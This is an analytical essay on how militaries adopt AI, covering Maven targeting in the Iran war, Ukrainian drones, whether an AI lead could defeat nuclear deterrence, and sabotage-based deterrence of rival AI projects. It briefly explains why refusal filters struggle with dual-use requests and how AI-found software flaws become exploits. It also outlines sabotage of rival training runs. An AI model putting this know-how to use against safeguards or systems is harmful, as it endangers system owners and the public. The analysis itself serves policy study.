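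The last step, changing the organization, is often the slowest. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully. Before radio, no one on land could reach a captain at sea, so senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz sees similar resistance to drones. The US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, was hesitant about them, and the military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Horowitz thinks Maven's video analysis was easier to adopt because it didn't threaten any high-status job.

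### Tanks and electricity

Horowitz uses "adoption capacity theory" to explain who gains from an innovation. An innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot per unit or requires disruptive changes to how a force works. High unit costs favor rich countries, while the need for disruptive change often hurts the strongest military, because its leaders rose by mastering the old way of fighting and see little reason to change. AI could also suit rich countries with few potential recruits, such as Australia and Israel, because machines can do some of the work of soldiers.

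The tank is a good example of disruption. Britain built the first tanks and used them on the Somme in September 1916. After the war, the Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having any. By May 1940, Germany had rebuilt its army, but France and Britain together still had at least as many tanks, and many of the French ones had thicker armor. The French had spread much of their tank force among the infantry, where it moved at walking pace. But the Germans concentrated theirs in armored divisions with motorized infantry and artillery, coordinated them by radio, and used aircraft to attack whatever was in their way. They reached the English Channel in about ten days, and France signed an armistice in June. Horowitz points out that both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and planes, and that Germany's advantage came from combining them in a new way.

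Germany was also lucky, because its attack depended on fooling the French and British about where the main blow would fall. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that if their generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing Germans. So 1940 shows that a country that invents a technology can lose to one that uses it better, but it's weaker evidence that better use guarantees victory. Germany's advantage also didn't last, because its enemies learned to fight the same way and built far more equipment.

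Ding and Dafoe think electricity is a better comparison for AI than tanks. It is a general-purpose technology that changed almost everything a military did, though slowly. The first industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but electricity didn't transform American manufacturing until the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory accordingly. Armed forces were also slow to adopt electricity. The British fleet had radio in 1900, but Germany didn't fully equip its air force with it until 1938. Electricity also helped armed forces indirectly, by making factories more productive. Britain had 154 military aircraft in 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the First World War.

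The Russian army tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces could listen to Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt them, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. To check whether the Russian military was just bad at new technology, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, and its best submarine classes matched foreign ones. They conclude that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a broad civilian industry.

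Horowitz suggested that commercial AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between militaries. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army can buy AI without being able to use it widely, just as it could buy a generator without electrifying its operations. Both could be right, because models spread faster than the ability to use them. Being first would then bring little advantage, but a country with more engineers and a stronger AI industry could keep its military lead for a long time.

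If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. This is a rough guess from a single case, and Ding and Dafoe concede in a footnote that new technologies may now take less time to produce benefits. AI's use in war today is consistent with such a delay, since the French used electric searchlights in the siege of Paris in 1870, decades before electricity changed how armies fought.

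Ding has since turned the argument into policy advice in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). Ding argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon", and proposes a national strategy for spreading AI.

### Smarter and faster forces

AGI could outdo human commanders by making better decisions or by making them faster. Weisiger argues that both advantages are smaller than they sound.

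Better decisions help less against an opponent who is hard to predict. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Against someone who chooses at random, even a genius wins only half the time. Commanders also try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose fairly often. But real people are bad at being random, and an AI that noticed their habits would win more than half the time. Intelligence also can't solve every problem. An AI might find the way through a well-prepared defense that loses the fewest lives, but thousands could still die.

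Speed has limits too. When something gives one side an advantage, the other side concentrates on countering it. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both armies put more effort into jamming their signals and hanging nets to catch them. An army run by AGI would also lose drones and vehicles constantly, so it could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them.

Weisiger still expects AGI to bring real gains, especially against countries that aren't ready for modern war, and expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the states that have them. The argument is most convincing for two advanced militaries fighting over territory. It is weaker if AGI invents something that nobody can quickly counter, which Weisiger doubts but can't rule out.

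### The case for fast adoption

AI is largely software, so a military can send a new version to every unit at once, whereas electricity needed wires, motors and rebuilt factories. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone that would look the same from the outside if an algorithm flew it. Palantir, Maven's main contractor, claims that the system's number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. From that claim, CSIS infers that Maven grew from 20,000 users in May 2025 to roughly 80,000 a year later. The Pentagon is also trying to spread AI beyond specialists through GenAI.mil, which FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes as a way to let the whole workforce experiment.

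AI can also help with its own adoption. Coding agents could connect old databases that would otherwise take engineers years to join, although neither the Pentagon nor its contractors have confirmed using such agents on Maven. Officers can now question Maven in ordinary English, so they have less to learn. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The official worked for an agency that helped run Maven, so may not be impartial.

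Some military uses of AI need little new hardware. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, lists scheduling repairs, moving fuel and ammunition, and translating intercepted messages. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone reports more than 200 uses of AI. AI can also aid hacking by finding software flaws, which requires no new weapon.

The boldest argument is that AI will speed up military science. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040, navies would have about a century's worth of progress at the old rate. They also think a new generation of models could suddenly make new uses possible.

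But somebody would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. Many of the security leaders Pruet and colleagues interviewed saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

Software can greatly shorten some of the steps, especially building systems and training people to use them. It does much less to speed up steps that require factories or threaten senior officers' careers. The pace of change will therefore vary across military uses of AI. Analysis and office work could change within months, while fleets could take decades.

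### Faster targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture. For each target, it suggested which unit should attack, by what route and with which weapons. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Officers had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this.

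The size of this improvement depends on the comparison. CSIS puts the pace at ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say it was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The evidence that AI saves labor is better. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 war with more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, because nobody is shooting back or trying to deceive the sensors, but a hundredfold difference in staff is large enough that AI would probably still save labor in a war.

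The first day was also unusual. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The United States chose when to start, so its staff could prepare many of the first targets in advance. The first day's total therefore reflects planning as well as speed.

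A count of targets doesn't show whether they were the right ones, and one of the places hit on the first day was a girls' school in Minab. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven performed. The clearest reported benefit was faster threat warnings for aircrews. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the head of Air Force special operations said AI cut the time to get these warnings to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

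Once targeting became so fast, the supply of weapons and, later, of targets limited the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry report that Manson's book on Maven puts the system's potential at 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, American forces would have worked through all 13,000 targets in less than three days if they had had enough weapons. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) reports that they fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) warned that the war was using up munitions that take a long time to replace. By July, targets were running out too. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, reportedly told Washington that the list "had been mostly exhausted".

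Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son had taken over. Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

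The most damaging mistake was a misjudgment about what the enemy would do. Two officials familiar with the early planning told War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. Placing naval forces there from the start could probably have prevented the closure. Maven helps commanders decide how to hit a target, which had little to do with this mistake. Future AI might help with judgments about the enemy too, but whether it will become better than people at strategy is one of the open questions that Pruet and colleagues list.

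Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues instead that the United States failed because it had adopted too little AI, and that tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have found Iran's launchers and perhaps kept the strait open. Nobody can test that claim. But even if Ferguson is right, the United States already had the best AI models; it lacked mass production and a willingness to reorganize.

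### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has no leading AI company and didn't invent the military drone. It now makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, according to Ferguson. Ukraine reported more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and about 180,000 targets hit in May 2026. These figures come mostly from the Ukrainian government, which has good reason to publish high ones. They also can't be compared with the American count in Iran, because a single soldier or truck can be a target in Ukraine.

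Ukraine's advantage is how quickly it adapts. Drone makers talk directly to units at the front and release new versions within weeks. Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon's plan, announced in December 2025, is to increase production to 300,000 by 2027. Fast adoption is therefore possible, at least for a country fighting for survival. The First World War similarly pushed the US Navy to finish its long-delayed move to radio.

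It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Ukraine uses AI to find targets in satellite images, drone video and hacked cameras, and more of its drones can now steer themselves. But earlier drones needed a human pilot, and the casualty figures don't separate piloted drones from self-steering ones. Russia also mass-produces drones. Ferguson believes Russia can no longer advance, which is a great achievement for Ukraine as the smaller country, but after more than four years neither side's drones have ended the war.

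### How China describes the problem

Chinese official language describes both a race to be first and a slower process of adoption. The 2017 national AI strategy set out to "build China's first mover advantage", in the translation that Horowitz quotes. The Chinese military's term for adopting AI is *zhinenghua*, or "intelligentization", which requires years of changes to equipment, training and command. Ding and Dafoe group the word with "electrification" and "computerization" because it describes a change across a whole force. They also cite Elsa Kania, a scholar of the Chinese military, on the military's interest in a more sudden advantage from "trump card" weapons that could cancel out American strengths. Kania expected that interest to shape the military's use of AI as well.

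China's civilian AI policy leans toward adoption. In August 2025, a War on the Rocks article found little public evidence that the state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. Chinese policymakers cared more about getting AI into wide use soon, and official policy arguably treated the competition as long-term.

That is close to what Ding recommends for the United States, but China may find it hard to do. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the US Senate that China looks much less like a technological superpower when measured by how well it spreads innovations instead of how many it produces. China's armed forces also have far less combat data for training AI than those of the United States or Ukraine, because they haven't fought a war since 1979.

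## Whether a lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Even if a country got through all these delays and turned its lead in AI into the strongest army in the world, it still couldn't safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's. Before 1945 a country like that would have needed a powerful ally to survive, but now its bombs are enough to deter an invasion. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. He argues that AI is unlikely to undo what nuclear weapons did to international politics.

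An army once had to beat the enemy's army before it could threaten the enemy's cities, so countries with larger economies and armies usually won. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy its enemy's cities even if its army is losing. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match and the new kind to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made the same point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, noting that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are real limits to what the United States can make Russia do.

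Nuclear weapons protect a country's vital interests much better than its marginal ones. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize disputed territory, or help China knock out American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call military superiority that leaves nuclear deterrence intact "subnuclear dominance", and reserve "strategic monopoly" for a lead that also cancels the other side's nuclear weapons. If rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the leader in AI gets richer and wins more of the smaller conflicts, but if they can't, it could dictate terms to everybody.

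For Katzke and Futerman, a decisive military advantage requires both a sudden leap in military power and the ability to defeat nuclear retaliation. A sudden leap also makes retaliation easier to defeat, because rivals don't get years of warning in which they could hide more missiles.

### Finding and destroying every launcher

The most direct way to overcome nuclear deterrence is to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". The attacker would have to hit silos, bombers, submarines and, in Russia and China, missile trucks that move around the country and hide in tunnels and under bridges. Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and the ocean is noisy. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear-missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without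 either crew noticing the other boat beforehand.

AI could combine many faint signals that people would miss to find submarines. Winter-Levy lists sonar data, the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, and the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, which satellite radar might detect. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines these sensors found. The US Navy was already fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were loud and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

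An attacker would have to find all of the defender's missile submarines at once, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam the attacker's sensors or keep its submarines close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if the oceans ever became transparent, the great powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't go.

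Even with very reliable weapons, an attacker can be unlikely to destroy every launcher. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 percent. In reality the failures would be linked, since one bad assumption could cause many shots to fail. That makes destroying all 100 more likely, but it also means that many launchers survive when the attack does fail.

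An attacker might accept some risk for a large enough prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large. If π is the probability that the first strike works, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt, then attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Ignoring I, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth at least 11 percent of the damage from retaliation. With a 50 percent chance, the prize has to be worth at least as much as the damage.

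But nobody would know π. Fearon points out that a first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that no country can rehearse it against the real enemy. AI could run more detailed simulations, but their assumptions would be equally untested. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* avoids the problem by assuming the point in dispute, that whoever wins the race to AGI will dominate so completely that no second strike is possible.

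### The limits of computation

Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* goes further than Fearon and argues that no computer could provide the complete picture that a splendid first strike requires. Lin's 2025 review, which has the same title, explains the two reasons.

The first problem is bad information. Sensors break, and enemies plant false reports. To use such data, a computer needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and it can't get that theory from the same unreliable data.

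The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it gets bigger. Suppose satellites see 50 objects, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are about a quadrillion possible combinations, and ten more objects multiply that number by about a thousand. For some problems of this kind, every known method takes impossibly long once there are enough objects, even methods that don't check every combination. More sensors can rule out some combinations, but they also give the computer more data to reconcile.

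Lin, who admires the book, notes two gaps in this argument. The result applies to the worst case, and the cases commanders face may be easier. An approximate answer can also take far less work than a perfect one. Neither gap helps an attacker much, because the defender can use decoys to make the problem harder, and if an approximate answer misses one submarine, the attacker could lose several cities. A better objection is that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't prove that any particular arsenal is too large to track. North Korea's, for example, has far fewer launchers than Russia's. Geist's argument gives good reason to doubt that more computing power alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't rule that out.

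The record so far supports Geist. Another review of the book, in Insight Turkey, traces the hope of seeing everything back to SAGE, an American air defense network of the 1950s. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. That period is over, and Iran was still attacking American forces nine months after the opening strikes.

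### Cutting off commanders and stopping missiles

An attacker could try to stop the launch order instead of destroying the missiles. AI-designed cyberattacks might disable the networks that connect leaders to their nuclear forces. Fearon's answer is to air-gap those networks (disconnect them from all others) and to protect the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. Even a successful cyberattack would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

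Randomness protects military plans as well as codes. If a general chooses a route by flipping a coin in private, no adversary, however intelligent, can predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. The same is true of a random move in the game of matching pennies.

Fearon admits having no answer if AI could brainwash a general, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the world's top five problems by then. Fearon calls this sort of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, no policy can protect against it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair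 warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect any particular breakthrough, and governments can't plan for a weapon that nobody can describe.

The remaining method is to shoot down the enemy's missiles after launch. A defense would have to be almost perfect, since a few warheads could kill millions. The attacker can add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also deliver warheads without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could even smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields, which showed that smuggling weapons can work.

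### The case that AI could weaken deterrence

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, agrees that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but thinks the main obstacle is cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a comparison strategists call the cost-exchange ratio, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading country's cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten, while its rival still pays the old prices.

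The leader could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would search for submarine wakes and missile trucks, laser satellites would search up to 200 meters below the ocean surface in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines detected. Tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors would target missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate warheads could also be much smaller, which might cut fallout deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make political leaders less reluctant to attack.

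The argument that a lead could overcome deterrence is stronger when it combines several capabilities than when it relies on a single weapon, because each capability makes the others more effective. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and an American first strike destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 30. If missile defense stops 90 percent of those, three get through. No leader would risk 30 nuclear explosions in American cities, but a reckless one might risk three, even though that would still be the worst disaster in American history.

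The cost arithmetic is weaker. Pimpale illustrates the reversal with an interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000, a factor of a hundred. With a factor of ten, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. Even ten looks hard to reach with the figures Pimpale takes from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research, development and office costs make up roughly half to 70 percent of their spending. If AI reduced all of that to zero, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove two-thirds to four-fifths of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that research, development and office costs also make parts expensive. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it's facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

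The American lead over China also has to last. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months, so China would probably get similar AI engineers before the United States had finished launching its satellites, and everyone could see those launches. Pimpale replies that building more silos and submarines would help only for a while, because the leader could counter each one for less than it cost to build. That may be true of silos, but a decoy or a smuggled bomb is much cheaper than a silo.

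Nuclear forces change slowly, which might also favor the attacker. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and wants the class to serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly speeds up science, such forces might not keep up with new ways of defeating them. So deterrence is most at risk if research speeds up, one country keeps the benefits to itself for years, and that country can also build quickly. Any one of these could happen, but all three together are much less likely, and even then the leader would have to trust an untested plan.

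### What the atomic monopoly was worth

The American atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the only real test of what a first mover gains from a revolutionary weapon when no other country can retaliate in kind.

The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States little leverage over the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket and conceded almost nothing. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, backed a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended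 the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied for nearly a year.

This was partly because the United States had few bombs, about 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American leaders were also reluctant to use the bomb again, and Stalin took care not to look frightened.

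The American nuclear monopoly did reassure Western Europe, and it may be one reason why Soviet forces didn't shoot down the planes supplying Berlin. After the monopoly ended in 1949, the United States stayed ahead in the number and quality of its nuclear weapons through the 1950s, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, but it still settled for a stalemate in Korea.

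A country whose AI could disarm its rivals would be stronger than the United States was in 1948, because it could do more than destroy cities. But its rivals would already have nuclear weapons, and the United States had no nuclear-armed rivals in 1948. The 1940s are only one case, but they suggest that a country with a large technical lead can't make others obey unless it is willing to carry out terrible threats.

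### Why a frightened state might strike first

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers expect it to do. If a government expects, even wrongly, that a rival will soon disarm it, it has a reason to act while its own missiles still deter. A preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage, could target data centers, chip factories, power plants or researchers, with methods from hacking to missiles.

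Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that the "imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop hotlines, treaties and ideas such as mutually assured destruction, whereas the apparent balance in AI can change within months.

Katzke and Futerman turn this into an argument against racing. If superintelligence really would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival should see the project as a threat to its existence. The racing state can then avoid a serious risk of war only if the rival doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't know about the project or thinks it can win the race itself. The rival might try a limited attack, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, and hope that the war stays limited. (They also model the race as a game.)

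States have considered preventive attacks on large powers more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though scholars dispute whether he wanted war or only wanted to threaten it. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but then let China test a bomb. Japan did attack the United States in 1941, which Mueller cites as a disastrous war begun out of desperation.

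Mueller expects deterrence to work about as well for AI as for other disputes, since leaders tend to avoid wars they know are very risky. China might not want to stop American progress if it expects to copy the results and use them better. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely for now. They think the danger would rise sharply if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

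A deliberate attack in peacetime therefore seems unlikely. Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. States may also prepare for such a moment in dangerous ways, as the Soviet Union did when it built "dead hand", a system that could help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states with little confidence in their second strike are more likely to integrate AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. Even a false American claim that AI will soon defeat China's deterrent could thus make nuclear war more likely.

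### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the fear of attack to create stability. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are easy to spy on and damage.

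The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was building. Hackers or bribed insiders could then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that didn't work, the attacker could openly hack the cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centers, and in the worst case threaten other targets. Burying a data center would give limited protection, since construction could take three to five times as long and hackers and insiders could still sabotage it.

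Hendrycks and colleagues also propose rules to keep this from turning into war. Governments should make the steps clear in advance, put large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs chatbots. They should also agree not to fortify their data centers, an idea modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

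*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and do enough damage to it. It is hopeful that states could improve both. There are reasons to doubt it:

- **The line is hard to see.** A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run may look like a commercial one from outside. A state that waits for proof could be too late, and a state that doesn't wait could start a war over a coding assistant.
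- **Sabotage may not do enough.** A company can keep copies of its models and restart a damaged training run. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. Rendall and colleagues also consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would do the job.
- **Secret weapons make poor threats.** Deterrence requires the rival to know what will happen. But if a government reveals how it would hack a data center, the owner can repair the flaw.
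- **The last steps aren't very believable.** If hacking fails, the attacker has to bomb a country with nuclear weapons. The missiles that make the leader's rivals hard to conquer also protect the leader's data centers.

Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a state openly seeking a strategic monopoly should expect sabotage, but that may not stop it. Under mutually assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires them to attack first, based on a guess about what a computer program will be able to do. MAIM could delay a reckless project, but governments could also use it to justify the preventive attacks it is supposed to make unnecessary.

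### Is slow progress more dangerous than speed?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the same RAND collection that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got. That uncertainty worsens the security dilemma and may tempt a state to strike early. Kreps therefore thinks quick progress could be safer than slow progress, if governments can follow it through published tests, computing power and electricity use. AGI itself might also calm crises by helping leaders predict how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions.

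Kreps's evidence comes from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Part of that history fits the argument well. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this supposed "missile gap" encouraged a huge American buildup.

The Cuban missile crisis fits much less well. By the fall of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, and American officials said so in public. A year later, Nikita Khrushchev was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for this publicly known weakness. Better information about who was ahead had given the weaker side a reason to gamble. Nuclear development had not been slow either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans, and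 its first thermonuclear device less than a year after theirs.

The promise of better predictions is also doubtful. Mueller expects decisions about war to be among the hardest things for AGI to forecast, because they depend on many factors and there are few past wars to learn from. Kreps acknowledges that shared models could repeat shared mistakes, and that a state hoping for a temporary edge has a reason to hide its progress. A race strengthens that reason, so states would find it hard to both move fast and be open about their progress.

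Kreps mostly compares fast, visible progress with slow, hidden progress. Slow, visible progress would reduce the same uncertainty and give countries time to build decoys, protect their command networks and replace vulnerable submarines. Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long time for misunderstandings. But Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that is even roughly right, there won't be a long period of uncertainty to shorten, and going faster would mainly leave less time to secure nuclear forces.

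## How the same AI serves civilian and military ends

International safeguards give inspectors a threshold for uranium, classifying anything enriched to 20 percent or more as "highly enriched". Enrichment also takes place in special plants that do little else. The threshold is imperfect because most of the effort of reaching bomb grade goes into the first few percent of enrichment.

A trained AI model has no such number. It is a file of parameters that is the same whether an accountant or a spy uses it.

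### Why training produces general skills

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing and computer code. A model predicts a program much better if it has picked up what the program does, so this training favors models that learn what programs do. The developer then sets tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as code that must pass a test, and strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Because this approach works on many kinds of problems, one model can now translate, write software and do advanced mathematics. Pruet and colleagues conclude that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data, but that claim is too sweeping.

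Training doesn't separate civilian skills from military ones. Both rely on overlapping sets of the model's billions of numbers, so a developer can't simply delete the ones used for hacking. Developers can keep a model from learning a narrow topic by leaving certain documents out of its training data. But a company that sells a coding assistant has to train it on code, and the same training helps the model hack.

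Developers can also train a model to refuse some requests, or use a second program to block them. Both safeguards rely on the request, which often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. An engineer testing an employer's network may make the same request as someone trying to break into it.

### Three skills, each with two uses

A program's owner and an attacker can use an AI model in the same way to find flaws in software. The model reads the code for places where the programmer trusted something an outsider can control, then runs the program with strange inputs to see whether it breaks. The owner then asks for a patch, while the attacker asks for an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Even the patch can help the attacker, because comparing the old and new versions shows where the flaw was, and many people are slow to install updates.

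In image analysis, civilian and military development diverge a little earlier. Developers train a model on millions of pictures until it can pick out edges, textures and shapes, then add a smaller set of labeled examples for a specific job. European farm agencies use images from the EU's Sentinel satellites to check that farmers who claim subsidies are growing what they say. The same starting model can learn to find military targets if the labels are for trenches and launch trucks instead of wheat and grass. But an army also needs sharper images, its own labeled examples and tests against deception, which farming companies have no reason to pay for. Sentinel's sharpest images have pixels ten meters wide, which is fine for monitoring a field but too coarse to tell one truck from another, and military targets may be hidden under camouflage nets.

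Delivery planning went from military to civilian use long before modern AI. In 1947, while working for the US Air Force, George Dantzig developed a general method for solving planning problems. It became known as linear programming, after the military's word "program" for a schedule of training and supply. In 1959 Dantzig and John Ramser published a method for routing trucks that deliver gasoline to service stations. The task is to minimize the total cost of all trips while every stop gets what it needs and no truck carries more than it can hold. The problem is the same whether the stops are shops or brigades. A manager can now describe it in ordinary English, and a language model will write the code to solve it.

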